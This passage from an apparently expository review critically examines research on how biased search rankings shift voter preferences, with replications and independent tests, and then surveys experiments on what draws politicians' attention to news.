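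Doubling the gain is reasonable if the aim is to measure a winning margin, because each voter who switches adds one vote to one side and takes one from the other. Suppose n voters split evenly between two candidates, and the favoured candidate's support then rises by a proportion p. That candidate now has (n/2)(1 + p) votes and the rival has (n/2)(1 − p). The lead is np votes, which as a share of the group is p, the VMP.

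Epstein and Robertson used VMP in this way to estimate W, the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn:

W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the proportion of voters with internet access and u is the proportion of those who are undecided. The formula is correct for two candidates and an even split, although Zweig rejects it because VMP combines two manipulations. Epstein and Robertson make their mistake in the sentence that introduces the formula, where they describe VMP as the proportion of undecided voters "who can be swayed", although only half that proportion switches.

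Their own example shows the difference. In it, 80 percent of voters are online, 10 percent of those are undecided, and VMP is 25 percent. In an electorate of a million people who all vote, 80,000 are online and undecided, with 40,000 leaning each way. Raising the favoured candidate's support by 25 percent means winning over 10,000 people. The split becomes 50,000 to 30,000, a lead of 20,000 votes or 2 percent of the electorate, as the formula predicts. If rankings swayed 25 percent of undecided voters, 20,000 people would switch, for a split of 60,000 to 20,000 and a lead of 4 percent. The formula gives the right margin, but a reader who takes the description literally will believe that twice as many people changed their minds.

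The formula works less well with three candidates, because VMP is then roughly three times the average gain per group, while a candidate's lead over any one rival usually grows by at most about twice the gain. Epstein and Robertson therefore put W at 75 to 100 percent of its two-candidate value. That range fits a candidate who starts with half of the undecided vote. If the three candidates start level and the favoured one takes votes equally from the other two, W is only 50 percent of its two-candidate value. In the Indian data, Gandhi improved against his strongest rival by 6.5 percentage points when favoured, Kejriwal by 4.8 and Modi by 7.2. The average is about 6, compared with a VMP of 10.6.

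A percentage increase also depends on how many supporters a candidate has at the start. Gandhi and Modi each gained about 4 percent of their groups, but this raised Gandhi's support by 25 percent and Modi's by only 7 percent, because Gandhi started with far fewer supporters. VMP can exceed 100 percent, as Zweig showed with an invented three-candidate example. In each of three groups of 600, the favoured candidate rises from 200 votes to 420. Across the three groups, that is 660 extra votes on a base of 600, or 110 percent.

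### Where the 20 percent and the 80 percent come from

The American experiments all produced VMPs well above 20 percent, so that part of the headline is accurate for people choosing between candidates they don't know. For Indian voters in a real campaign, VMP was 10.6 percent. It reached 19.8 percent only after Epstein and Robertson removed 56 people who had supported the favoured candidate before the search but not afterwards. Zweig identifies this adjusted figure as the source of the 20 percent in the paper's summary.

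Removing the people who moved away from the favoured candidate automatically raises the result, in this case nearly doubling it. The net gain of 77 votes was the 133 people who moved towards that candidate minus the 56 who moved away. Without those 56, the base falls to 672 and the gain rises to 133, which gives 19.8 percent. Epstein and Robertson justify the step by supposing that a search company could identify voters who react against biased rankings and show them something else. But they identified these voters only by which way they moved, and some had probably changed their minds for unrelated reasons. If the rankings had no effect and 56 people happened to move each way, the same procedure would give a VMP of 8 percent.

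The 133 to 56 split is still strong evidence that ranking had some effect in India, since random changes of mind should roughly balance across the three groups. But the effect was about half as large as the headline figure. In an article for general readers that TRANSCEND Media Service republished, Epstein wrote that rankings in the Indian experiment could boost a candidate's support by more than 20 percent.

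The 80 percent figure is for moderate Republicans in the online American experiment. Zweig attributes it to the Indian study, but the highest figure there was 72.7 percent, for unemployed men from Kerala. Both groups were tiny. The paper's main text does not give their sizes, but the number of initial supporters in each can be estimated from the confidence intervals, which follow the usual formula for a proportion with that number as the sample size. The 80 percent figure corresponds to a rise from about 20 supporters to 36, and the 72.7 percent figure to a rise from about 11 to 19.

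Researchers who examine dozens of small groups will find some extreme results by chance, in both directions. Among conservative women in India, for example, VMP was −11.8 percent. Zweig compares the procedure to throwing a die until a run of sixes turns up. Epstein and Robertson themselves called their groups "somewhat arbitrary", but *What would happen if Twitter sent consequential messages* (Epstein, Tyagi and Wang, 2023) omits this qualification. It says that biased results could shift undecided voters' preferences "by as much as 80%", without mentioning that the figure came from one subgroup.

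The paper suggests that noticing the bias makes people more susceptible to it, but this is also uncertain. In the online experiment, VMP was 45.0 percent among the 120 people who noticed and 36.3 percent among the 1,280 who did not, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. In India, only 10 people noticed. Awareness does seem to have given people little protection.

### How large the effect could be in an election

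Epstein and Robertson thought that a vote manipulation power (VMP) of at least 20 percent should be fairly easy to achieve in real elections. If 60 percent of voters are online and 10 percent of those are undecided, their formula gives a controllable margin of 1.2 percent. If the 6-point average improvement among Indian voters is used instead of the 20 percent VMP, the margin falls to about 0.4 percent. That would still have been enough to overturn the 2010 Australian election, which they say was decided by 0.24 percent.

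Both estimates assume that every undecided voter with internet access searches for the candidates and sees heavily biased results, and that the effect lasts until polling day. The experiments measured preferences immediately after a single search, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the change may be temporary. They speculate that repeated exposure over weeks would strengthen it, as repeated advertising does for brands. But during those weeks voters also see speeches, advertisements and news from the other side, which participants in the experiments did not see between their first and second votes.

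SEME is roughly similar in size to the effect of Fox News arriving in American towns, though Epstein and Robertson call the Fox effect small beside theirs. A 2007 study by DellaVigna and Kaplan credited Fox's arrival with moving 0.4 to 0.7 percent of votes to conservative candidates. That figure is a share of all votes, whereas VMP is a percentage increase among undecided people who have just used a search engine. In Epstein and Robertson's own example of an election with a 2 percent margin, 1 percent of voters switch. If the Indian result of 3.6 percent is used in the same example, about 0.3 percent do.

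### Claims that Google decided elections

According to the 2015 paper, search rankings could be affecting close elections, deliberately or not. Epstein made a much stronger claim in ProMarket in 2018, arguing that Google "has likely been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. Nearly 25 percent of national elections are won by margins under 3 percent, according to the paper, but rankings could have decided all of those only if they had favoured the eventual winner every time. Overturning a 3 percent margin in the paper's example electorate would also take a vote manipulation power (VMP) of 37.5 percent, about the level measured in the experiments among Americans who had never heard of the candidates.

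In his Senate testimony, Epstein said that Google "shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton" in 2016. Kruzel (2019), in *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results*, examined the research behind this estimate, which ranged from 2.6 million to 10.4 million votes. Epstein's team collected search results from 95 people, 21 of them undecided, over the 25 days before the election, and paid online workers to rate the results for bias. The team discarded results from Gmail users, which appeared less biased, because it suspected that Google had identified these users and sent them neutral results. That is possible, but the results could also have appeared less biased because Google was not favouring Clinton. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies algorithms at Northwestern University, told Kruzel that the paper didn't explain its calculation well enough for anyone to check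 it.

Epstein also told Kruzel that he had never said Google deliberately manipulated the 2016 election. That is hard to reconcile with his 2023 testimony, in which he said Google's leaders had promised to defeat Trump and then "made good on this promise" in 2020. He also predicted in that testimony that, without monitoring, Google could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in 2024.

The Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019) describes a similar estimate for the 2018 midterms. Epstein tracked 47,300 searches by dozens of undecided voters in three California congressional districts and calculated that Google's results had persuaded 35,455 people to vote for Democrats. Ramesh Srinivasan, who studies technology and politics at UCLA, questioned how many undecided voters use Google to choose a candidate. The formula doesn't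 account for this, because i counts people with internet access, whether or not they search.

Google has consistently denied any manipulation. Communications of the ACM's *Search Engine Agendas* quotes Amit Singhal, then Google's head of search, as saying that the company "has never ever re-ranked search results on any topic" to manipulate users' feelings. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told Congress in December 2018 that Google had investigated Epstein's work and found its methods flawed. Google's written answers to senators the following year, *Questions for the Record for Karan Bhatia*, state that no single employee can change how Search works. If that is accurate, it answers Epstein's worry about a rogue engineer, but outsiders can't easily check it.

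These denials mostly concern intent, and rankings can favour a candidate without anyone intending it. If an algorithm rewards popular pages, a candidate who attracts more favourable coverage may rise in the results, win supporters and attract still more attention. Epstein and Robertson called this a digital bandwagon effect, and Google's assurances do not rule it out. The European Commission also fined Google $2.7 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. That decision shows that a dominant search engine can tilt its results for years, though it concerned shopping rather than politics.

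### What would show that real rankings were biased

The experiments show what biased rankings can do, but not whether Google's rankings are biased. Finding out requires a record of the results real people saw, since a search engine can show different users different pages. In 2015, Epstein and Robertson thought regulators would find customised bias almost impossible to detect. Robertson later helped develop a partial solution. In *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) had 187 participants install a browser extension that saved the results pages on their own computers. In The Conversation's *When will Google defend democracy*, Robertson argued that accurate monitoring of the 2018 elections was feasible with a little help from Google, and that without it "things look bleak".

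An auditor also needs a way to score the results. Researchers at Stanford collected the first page of Google results for every candidate for federal office in 2018, about 4 million links over six months. They scored news sources by whether Trump or Clinton supporters shared them on Twitter, and found mostly centrist sources and no overall favouritism towards either party (Stanford News, *Search results not biased along party lines, Stanford scholars find*, 2019). This evidence is much broader than that from Epstein's 95 volunteers, and it counts against a large partisan tilt in the choice of sources. But because the audit scored outlets rather than individual articles, it would give the same score to a centrist newspaper's damaging investigation of one candidate and its friendly profile of the other. It also left out campaign websites, social media and encyclopedia entries.

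The hardest part is deciding what unbiased results would look like. Epstein told the Los Angeles Times that Breitbart, a right-wing site, should appear more often on Google because so many people read it. Safiya Noble, a UCLA professor who studies search engines, objected to the idea that Google should balance well-resourced newsrooms with "disinformation sites". Ranking by readership, by reliability or by equal space for each candidate would produce different lists, and each would look biased to someone who preferred another standard. Epstein found more links to conservative sites on Bing and Yahoo than on Google, but this doesn't establish which search engine was closer to neutral.

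A sudden change in the rankings could provide better evidence, because an auditor could compare the same search engine before and after it. Epstein testified that Google turned off its political bias on the day three senators wrote to its chief executive about his findings. The letter is dated 5 November 2020, two days after the presidential election, when the news and people's searches were changing anyway. A convincing test would need the same searches from similar users over a period without such an event, and raters who did not know which pages came from before the change.

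Even a complete audit of candidate searches would reveal little about agenda-setting, because someone who types a politician's name has already chosen the subject. When someone searches for "problems with the water supply", the ranking may put sewage first or groundwater first. Neither order need favour a party, so both could score as neutral in an audit that measured only partisanship.

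## Later tests of whether search ranking changes opinions

Since 2015, Epstein and a changing set of co-authors have kept using their mock search engine and have repeatedly found that biased search rankings shift preferences. Independent researchers have changed more of the experimental design, and have mostly found effects that are smaller or hard to distinguish from zero.

### A replication with British candidates

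Just before Britain's general election in May 2015, Epstein and colleagues recruited 3,600 people online, 86 percent of them American, to choose between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. They kept the short biographies, the 30 web pages and the 15-minute limit, and again measured vote manipulation power (VMP). They left out neutral pages, so everyone could open 15 pages that favoured Cameron and 15 that favoured Miliband. The search results listed all of one candidate's pages before the other's for the biased groups, and alternated between the candidates for a control group.

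A third of the participants searched without any warning about bias. VMP among them was 39.0 percent, compared with 37.1 percent in the 2015 online experiment. Of the 800 people in this group who saw biased rankings, 182 switched to the favoured candidate and 29 switched away, a net gain of 19 percent of the 800. The net gain in 2015 was almost the same.

The candidates were a little better known than Gillard and Abbott had been. Participants rated their familiarity with Cameron at 5.2 out of 10 and with Miliband at 2.8. The researchers still describe their results as an upper bound on how much biased rankings could sway undecided voters, because they had picked the most slanted pages they could find and their participants were unlikely to have strong opinions about either man.

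### Alerts about ranking bias

The remaining participants saw a warning. Half saw a banner above the results naming the candidate the rankings favoured. The other half also saw a label beside each result showing which candidate that page favoured.

| | No alert | Banner | Banner and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMP | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| Net gain as a share of everyone shown biased results | 19.1% | 11.0% | 6.5% |
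| Participants who mentioned bias | 8.1% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| VMP among those who mentioned bias | 67.9% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| VMP among those who did not | 36.8% | 23.6% | 13.3% |

The banner removed over 40% of the effect, and the labels removed more. The labels also let readers see that the pages switched sides at the 16th result, and these readers clicked on that part of the list much more often.

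Without an alert, people who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than people who didn't. Epstein and colleagues suggest that these people may have taken the slant as a sign of the candidate's merit. But this group was small, and the study measured noticing poorly. The alert banner told every participant in the biased groups that the rankings were biased, yet only about a fifth mentioned bias when the researchers asked whether anything had bothered them.

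The researchers also conclude that only alternating the results between candidates eliminates the effect. This is close to true by definition, because an alternating list favours neither candidate. Alternating is still useful when an issue has two clear sides and someone has correctly sorted the pages. An alert needs the same sorting, which is much harder for a question like "What are the main problems with our water supply?"

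Warnings have worked less well in health searches. *Manipulating Google's Knowledge Graph Box to Counter Biased Information Processing* tested different messages in the information box beside search results, which listed equal numbers of pages for and against vaccination in random order. According to Epstein and colleagues, generic warnings about misleading information did little unless they came with clear facts. The full title of *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, an experiment on Covid-19 vaccines for children, adds that warning banners "may backfire". These warnings were about false information rather than ranking, so the findings don't contradict the election result, but they suggest that it may not apply to other warnings.

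### Other topics and repeated searches

The original group next tried subjects other than elections. In *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) used the same search engine with 1,137 Americans and three questions: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. They included only people without strong opinions on the topic. VMP, which they renamed "manipulation power", was 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 percent respectively.

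In the experiment on artificial intelligence, 246 people saw biased search results. The number who supported the view their results favoured rose from 124 to 155, a net gain of 13 percent of the group. Afterwards, the views of people whose rankings favoured AI were 1.8 points more favourable on an 11-point scale than those of people whose rankings opposed it, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. For fracking, the gap was about 0.8 standard deviations.

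These are large effects, and they show that the result doesn't depend on candidates or voting. But 38 percent of the people shown slanted results about AI noticed the bias, and some of them may have guessed what the researchers expected. The data are also older than the publication date suggests, because Epstein and Li ran the AI and fracking experiments in March 2016, when participants rated their familiarity with the arguments about AI at about 3 out of 10.

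The group had speculated in its 2015 paper that repeated exposure would strengthen the effect. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, tested this with 528 Americans who had not yet decided how to vote in the 2016 presidential election. Participants rated their familiarity with both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton at about 8 out of 10. Some searched once, while others searched three times in a row, with partly new pages each time but the same bias.

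VMP was 11.5 percent for people who searched once, a net gain of roughly 6 percent of the group. That VMP is close to the 10.6 percent among Indian voters in 2014. Two experiments with well-known politicians have now produced much smaller effects than the experiments with little-known ones, as expected if familiarity with a politician makes people harder to sway.

Among those who searched three times, VMP rose from 14.3 to 20.2 and then 22.6 percent. The percentages and test statistics imply that the favoured candidates started with 84 supporters among 176 people and had gained 12 after the first search, 17 after the second and 19 after the third, so the increase after the first search amounts to seven more supporters. The researchers did not preregister the study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. All three searches also took place in one session,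 with the same questions after each, so the result is weak evidence about repeated exposure over weeks.

The same paper reports larger rises on imitations of Twitter and of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. On the Twitter imitation, VMP rose from 49.7 to 69.1 percent over three exposures. But the researchers had gone back to using Australian politicians whom participants barely knew, and they inserted negative news alerts about one candidate instead of reordering the same pages.

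### Ten balanced results

The most informative independent test is *This Is Not What We Ordered*, by Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021). They tested whether order alone could change opinions when the first page of results contained equal amounts of material for each side. Their preregistered study used five topics on which most people have mild views: social networking sites, zoos, the safety of mobile phone radiation, a ban on bottled water, and whether obesity is a disease.

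Each participant saw ten real search results on one topic, five supporting a claim such as "zoos should exist" and five opposing it. The researchers ordered the results with little, moderate or extreme bias. The extreme order put all five results on one side before all five on the other, while the order with little bias mixed the two sides throughout the list. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the page, and they rated their opinion on a seven-point scale before and after seeing the results.

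Of the 364 people in the analysis, 70 percent changed their answer by at least one point. The average size of the change was 1.06 points and did not differ detectably between the three levels of bias (p = 0.19). In a Bayesian analysis, the data were 8.6 times more likely if ranking had no effect on this measure than if it had one. Participants also did not see the slanted lists as less diverse than the mixed ones.

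The choice of measure complicates this apparent failure to replicate the search engine manipulation effect (SEME). The preregistered plan was to analyse the direction of change as well as its size, counting moves towards zoos as positive and moves against them as negative. Draws and colleagues instead analysed only the absolute size of the change, explaining that half the slanted lists favoured each side, so movements in opposite directions could have cancelled out. They could have solved that problem by counting movement towards the favoured side as positive. Absolute change does not distinguish people who moved towards the side the ranking favoured from people who moved away from it.

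In the British replication, 26 percent of people who saw biased rankings without alerts changed their vote, compared with 23 percent of people who saw alternating results, a difference that chance could easily explain. An analysis that counted only how many people changed their vote would therefore have found no clear effect of ranking. But those who switched in the biased groups moved towards the favoured candidate by 182 to 29. Searching led some people in both groups to change their vote, and ranking mostly determined which way they switched.

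Draws and colleagues did look at direction in a later, exploratory analysis. The average changes were:

| Ranking bias | List favoured support | List favoured opposition | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | +0.13 | +0.11 | 0.02 |
| Moderate | +0.21 | +0.04 | 0.17 |
| Extreme | +0.50 | −0.17 | 0.67 |

The gap grows with the bias, as SEME predicts, and reaches about half a standard deviation in the extreme condition (p = 0.01). The researchers did not plan this comparison, and its p-value is above the stricter threshold of 0.006 they set for their main tests. The topic was obesity for more than half the participants and zoos for only nine. Still, the study is better read as weak evidence for an effect of extreme ranking bias than as evidence against one.

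### Order or exposure

Draws and colleagues were mainly interested in whether rankings work through an order effect or an exposure effect.

Suppose an adviser searches for whether to ban a fertiliser and gets ten pages, with those in favour of a ban listed first. Each page in favour scores +1 and each page against scores −1. If only exposure matters, her opinion moves in line with the simple average of the scores of the pages she reads. If order matters too, higher pages count for more, with weights in this example falling by one per page from 10 for the first to 1 for the last.

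| Pages in the list | What she reads | Exposure only | Exposure and order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for, 5 against | All ten | 0 | 0.45 |
| 5 for, 5 against | The top four | 1 | 1 |
| 8 for, 2 against | All ten | 0.6 | 0.89 |

In the first row, the pages in favour have a total weight of 40 and those against have 15, so the weighted average is (40 − 15)/(40 + 15), or 0.45. This is the only row in which a shift would have to come from the order of the pages, because in the other two she would move towards a ban even if she gave every page the same weight.

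The experiments by Epstein's group resemble the second row, because participants mostly read the first screen of results, which was heavily one-sided. Exposure alone could therefore explain the group's results. A finding that order has no effect on people who read both sides would not contradict them.

Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "order effects". Epstein and colleagues write that SEME works "largely through order effects", but they include the tendency to click on whatever comes first. In the terms used by Draws and colleagues, that tendency determines what people read, and exposure to what they read changes their opinions.

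To test for an order effect in the narrow sense, Draws and colleagues analyzed the 77 participants who had opened equal numbers of supporting and opposing pages. These participants' opinions changed by about the same amount whichever side came first (p = 0.85). But 77 people are probably too few to detect an effect smaller than about 0.6 SD. They had also read the titles and snippets of pages they didn't open, so their exposure may not have been balanced.

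The evidence for exposure is more positive. In the extreme condition, 74 percent of the pages that people opened supported the claim when the supporting results came first, compared with 32 percent when they came last. Across the whole study, people who opened a larger share of supporting pages tended to move further towards supporting the claim (correlation 0.34). This analysis was also exploratory, and participants chose their own pages. People who were already becoming more favourable to zoos might have opened more pages that defended them, although the researchers found no sign that initial opinions affected what people clicked.

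The distinction between exposure and order matters for an adviser who reads all of a short list. If only exposure counts, moving groundwater from first to fifth place in a five-item answer would have little effect on her view, but leaving it out could have a large one. If order counts too, the move alone could shift her view. For someone who opens two links out of thirty, rank matters in both cases because it affects which links they open.

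### Other independent tests

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, also reordered up to ten results on debated questions, using the most and least biased orders according to an automatic measure. Across all 225 trials with real web pages, the bias of the list did not significantly predict people's final opinions (p = 0.25). The result was even weaker in 200 trials with articles written by a language model.

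Participants clicked on a result in fewer than half of the trials with real pages. In the 99 trials where they did, a maximally biased list moved opinions by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale compared with a balanced one (p = 0.036). This is close to half of the 0.67-point gap that Draws and colleagues found between lists slanted in opposite directions. Half is the appropriate comparison because only one of the two lists here was slanted. It also makes sense that people who opened nothing were harder to influence. But participants decided whether to click after seeing the ranking, so this comparison is not fully randomised, and the result only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

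People who already have opinions seem harder to sway through ranking. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, Wang and Liu (2024) gave 1,321 such people three searches in a row on topics such as homework and school uniforms. The biased pages began with results that agreed with the participant, and other pages began with opposing results. When opposing results came first, people clicked on more results and went further down the list, apparently looking for pages that agreed with them.

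On average, participants' opinions became 0.8 points milder on the seven-point scale, and almost all of the change came after the first search. The number of biased pages in a session made no significant difference. The study is a demanding test of whether slanted results entrench opinions, because most participants already held fairly strong views and had little room to become more extreme. It is less informative about undecided people, whom Epstein's group studied.

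*Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) reports a similar difficulty with searchers who hold strong opinions. Those shown biased results tended to read more content that opposed their views, but 19 percent of participants abandoned the search, possibly in reaction to the results. A party spokesman on water policy may be more like these searchers than like an American choosing between Gillard and Abbott.

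Evidence is stronger when researchers change which pages appear. *The Impact of Search Engine Selection and Sorting Criteria on Vaccination Beliefs* (Allam, Schulz and Nakamoto, 2014), which predates the first SEME paper, compared ordinary Google with versions that emphasised pages for or against vaccination. Epstein and colleagues cite it as evidence that the composition and ranking of results can affect beliefs about vaccine safety. The study changed both the content and the order of results, so it cannot separate their effects.

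Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, came closer to everyday conditions by using live Google results. In six experiments, they randomly assigned 1,658 people to search for opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, beliefs on all six topics differed in the direction of the assigned phrase, by 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates at the low end and 1.39 for nuclear energy at the high end.

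The search phrase could have suggested an answer, so the researchers tested this with 251 people, using the health effects of caffeine as the topic. Everyone saw the same balanced results under different search phrases, and their beliefs did not differ. In another experiment, 674 people chose a food or drink they were unsure about and typed their own search, but the researchers secretly returned results for either its "health benefits" or its "health risks". Beliefs differed by 0.68 points between the two groups. The paper reports this as 1.97 SD, but its test statistic implies about 0.35 SD, and 1.97 appears to be the SD itself.

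These experiments provide good independent evidence for the exposure effect, since people adopted the view that their results mostly expressed. They also show that results can favour one side even when the search engine does not. Participants who wrote their own search terms tended to choose terms that leaned slightly towards what they already believed, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24 across six topics. Search terms also limit which subjects appear, so an adviser who searches for "sewage fines" will miss most of what she might have learned about groundwater.

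Wang, He and colleagues (2026) reused some of the Draws material in *From SERPs to Sound*. They gave 483 people an AI-generated podcast and a page of ranked results with a short AI overview, both on the same topic. Opinions changed more when the podcast came first, and more on moderately controversial topics than on highly controversial ones. But the podcast took the same side as the ranking, so the study does not isolate the effect of ranking order.

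### What would settle the dispute

Researchers have firmly established that heavily biased rankings can change the stated preferences of people without firm opinions, at least for a few minutes. The size of the effect is less certain, because nearly all the large estimates come from one group using one mock search engine. Independent evidence that ranking itself has an effect comes mostly from exploratory results. Researchers still disagree about whether order matters once people have read both sides, and none of these studies measured whether the changes lasted for weeks.

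An independent team could answer most of this with one preregistered experiment. Participants would see ten results on an unfamiliar question. The team would randomly vary whether the list was balanced or had eight results on one side, which side came first, and whether participants had to read all ten or could choose. Among people who read all of a balanced list, any difference in opinion between the two orders would be an order effect. Comparing them with people who chose freely would show how much of ranking's effect comes from changing what people read.

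The main measure should be movement towards the favoured side, with a second round of questions some weeks later. Detecting a gap of 0.2 SD between two groups would take about 400 people in each group, which is more than Draws and colleagues had in their whole study.

The same design could test agenda-setting if the ten results covered different problems instead of two sides of one question. Some participants would see results about sewage first, others would see results about groundwater first, and all would then rank the problems by importance. None of the experiments described here did this.

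## Experiments on politicians' attention and on framing

Most participants in the news and search experiments were members of the public. Experiments on politicians are rarer and usually smaller, because politicians are busy and many refuse to take part. Politicians may also respond differently from the public, because they have staff who filter what reaches them and professional reasons to care about what voters, rivals and journalists are reading.

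### A television report on home health care

In *Media and agenda setting*, Cook, Tyler and colleagues (1983) tested whether a single television report on home health care changed how important the issue seemed to the general public, interest-group leaders and government policymakers, and whether it changed policy. Researchers rarely learn about a broadcast early enough to interview people beforehand. For this series of experiments, journalists disclosed their forthcoming investigations, so the researchers could interview people before and after the broadcasts.

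The broadcast influenced how important the public and policymakers considered the issue, but apparently didn't influence interest-group leaders in this way. People who campaign on an issue probably already rate it highly, so their ratings have little room to rise, as with inflation in the Yale newscasts.

Policy also changed. Cook and colleagues attribute this to journalists and government staff working together, not to increased public concern. In *The Journalism of Outrage*, Protess, Cook and colleagues (1992) found that investigative journalists often collaborate with policymakers to set the agenda for reform, although people tend to picture the two as adversaries.

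Congress was also interested in home health care before the broadcast. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Home Health Care Fraud and Abuse* (1981) records that the subcommittee began examining Medicare's home health programme in March 1981, focusing on a group of agencies around Chicago, and held hearings that May. Congress had held more than a dozen hearings on home health services since 1975.

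Some of what looks like media influence on policy comes from journalists dealing directly with officials. A researcher who had only surveyed people before and after the broadcast, and then looked for new policy, would have seen concern rise and a reform follow, and would probably have concluded, wrongly, that public concern produced the reform. An assistant that only answers an adviser's questions has no equivalent of the journalists' direct dealings with officials.

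### The same information from a newspaper and from an email

A politician who raises an issue from the news may be responding to the information itself, which could have reached her in other ways. She may also be responding to its appearance in the news. Sevenans calls this a media channel effect in *How Mass Media Attract Political Elites' Attention*. Studies that compare newspaper coverage with parliamentary debates can't easily separate the two, because journalists and politicians learn of the same events.

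Sevenans separated them by giving politicians the same information from different sources. Between March and August 2015, researchers interviewed 410 members of parliament, ministers and party leaders (269 in Belgium, 76 in Canada and 65 in Israel). Each politician rated 15 invented pieces of information on a laptop. Three of these, on housing, education and diversity, were part of the experiment.

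Each piece consisted of a source and a subject line. One Canadian subject line stated that 14 percent of young people do not finish high school, with the figure attributed to a research centre. Some politicians, chosen at random, saw it as an article in *The Globe and Mail*, and others saw it as a report emailed to them personally. They then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to look at the full information.

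The average rating was 6.01, and the newspaper label raised ratings by 0.59 points (95 percent confidence interval about 0.3 to 0.9). Ratings had a standard deviation of 2.80, so the effect was about 0.2 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve and politicians opened everything they rated above 7, they would open about 32 of every 100 items that arrived by email and about 40 of every 100 that appeared in a newspaper.

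The issue affected politicians' ratings more than the channel did. Politicians rated the diversity item 2.05 points below the housing item, and appearing in a newspaper raised ratings on average by less than a third of that gap. The newspaper label raised the diversity item's rating by 0.93 points, compared with 0.36 for housing and 0.47 for education. These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, publicity helps most with issues that politicians would otherwise ignore.

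The effect was about 0.6 points in Belgium, 0.9 in Canada and 0.1 in Israel. Sevenans concludes that it holds across the three countries because the differences between them were not statistically significant. But with only 65 Israeli politicians, the true effect in Israel could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and +0.8 points, so the experiment provides little evidence about that country. The channel effect also did not differ detectably between younger and older politicians, or between government and opposition. Opposition politicians were more interested in the items overall, rating them 0.60 points higher than government politicians did.

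Newspapers and emails differ in more than publicity. Sevenans tried to keep credibility constant by naming an expert source in every subject line, but politicians may still treat an editor's decision to print something as a recommendation. The wording also suggested a difference in length, because the newspaper version was an "article" and the email version a "report". The ends of the scale referred to reading all of the information, so a busy politician might prefer the article because it sounds shorter. Some of the 0.59 points may therefore have nothing to do with the media.

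### From noticing a story to acting on it

A politician may read an article about school dropouts without coming to think the issue is more important. *What Draws Political Elites' Attention and Why* catalogued a week of Belgian news, then asked members of the Flemish parliament which stories from a random sample they remembered, which they had discussed with colleagues and which they planned to act on.

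The politicians remembered the stories with the most coverage, much as anyone else would. Relevance to their work mattered more when they decided what to discuss or act on. The researchers expected stories about party competition to start conversations, and stories within the parliament's powers or the politician's own speciality to lead to plans for action. They also point out that politicians' staff digest incoming information and discard what they can't use. An AI assistant that summarises the news for those staff would therefore add to filtering that already happens.

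*Media Effects on Politicians* (Helfer, 2016) tested in an experiment which features of a news report make politicians want to act. In June 2014, 50 members of the lower house of the Swiss parliament each read about four invented news reports and rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether they would respond to each with parliamentary action, such as asking a question. The reports varied at random in five ways, including whether they appeared in a tabloid or a quality newspaper and whether the news was good or bad (for example, that fewer or more people were unemployed).

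Bad news raised the rating by 1.02 points compared with good news. A quality newspaper raised it by 0.41 compared with a tabloid, and an issue that voters associate with the politician's own party raised it by 0.43. Blaming parliament for a development made no detectable difference.

Bad news had the largest effect on newcomers. Helfer estimates that it raised the rating given by someone who had just entered parliament by 1.55 points, and that each year of experience reduced this effect by 0.075 points. The effect would be about 0.8 points after ten years and would disappear after about twenty. Experienced politicians may have learned that a bad unemployment figure is often gone from the news within a week, or they may need publicity less.

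The preference for bad news also fits how Belgian politicians use news coverage. Sevenans, Walgrave and Vos (2015), writing for Democratic Audit UK, found that members of parliament respond to the news mainly for partisan reasons, using negative and conflict-filled stories to attack their opponents.

Helfer also asked the Swiss politicians to rate each issue's current political importance on a seven-point scale. For each additional point of importance, their willingness to act on a report about the issue was 0.14 points higher. If importance caused this difference, moving an issue from the bottom of the scale to the top would add 0.84 points, less than the effect of bad news. But the politicians rated importance after deciding whether to act, so their decisions could have influenced their ratings instead.

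Politicians' average willingness to act was only 2.52 out of 7, even though saying yes required nothing of them. Most news reports do not prompt most politicians to act. Helfer notes that news could still have a large effect on a parliament as a whole, since each report may prompt a different member.

### What Danish candidates clicked on

Both of these experiments relied on politicians predicting their own behaviour, whereas political scientists at Aarhus University recorded what politicians did. In October 2021, about a month before Denmark's local elections, they emailed 6,281 candidates from the main parties and offered each a short report on their region. Half of the emails offered a report on public schools and half a report on climate change. The emails also varied in whether the report would contain statistics, public opinion, party positions or media coverage. The researchers recorded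 who clicked on the link in the email within two weeks.

The researchers expected candidates to be most interested in rival parties and least interested in statistics. The results, based on 6,035 candidates, were:

| Report offered | All candidates | Sitting councillors |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 26.9% | 28.9% |
| Public opinion | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| Parties' positions | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| Media coverage | 23.2% | 18.9% |

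Statistics drew 3.7 percentage points more clicks than media coverage (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 6.7). The 2.5-point gap between statistics and parties' positions could be due to chance. Sitting councillors preferred statistics more strongly, by 10 points over media coverage, but this comparison was exploratory.

The topic again mattered about as much as anything else the researchers varied. Candidates clicked on 27.2 percent of emails about schools and 23.4 percent of those about climate change, a gap of 3.8 points.

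The researchers also interviewed 18 of the candidates. Many said they would hear about a problem from citizens and then check statistics to see whether it was real. Several distrusted the media's choice of problems, and one complained that journalism had become a matter of "producing attention-getting headlines". But they felt they had to follow the news closely because it might influence voters.

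### Why the two results seem to disagree

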